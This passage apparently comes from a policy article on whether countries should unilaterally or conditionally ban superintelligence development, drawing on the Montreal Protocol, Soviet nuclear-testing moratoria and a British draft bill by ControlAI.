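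A country that has already stopped its own companies from developing superintelligence could also negotiate more convincingly. It could show other governments how its inspections work, and its companies would have a reason to want foreign rivals under the same rules. This happened with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The United States banned them in most aerosol sprays in 1978. American manufacturers resisted further limits at home, but by 1986 they supported international ones, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the following year. However, manufacturers had cheap substitutes for CFCs in sprays, while AI companies have no substitute for what they expect to gain from superintelligence.

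Nuclear testing is a less encouraging precedent. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped his country's tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The missile treaty that the two men signed later that year, one of the successes that Sanders's argument relies on, required both sides to give up weapons together.

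Britain has less of a lead to lose by acting first, because few of the leading developers apart from Google DeepMind do much of their work there. For the same reason, a British ban would do less to delay superintelligence, and its main value would be diplomatic. ControlAI's draft would require the home secretary to hold an international ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year. Other governments might take those meetings more seriously if Britain had already accepted the limits it was proposing.

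Legislators could also make part of a ban conditional. Before it could take effect, the Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the chemicals it restricted. Congress could pass a law that would take effect once China adopted equivalent limits and let American inspectors check them. This would meet Hassabis's and Amodei's condition, but the companies could keep racing while each government waited for the other. Alternatively, Congress could start the pause immediately and end it after a year unless other countries had joined. That would limit the disadvantage of acting first, but a rival that wanted the lead would know exactly how long to wait.
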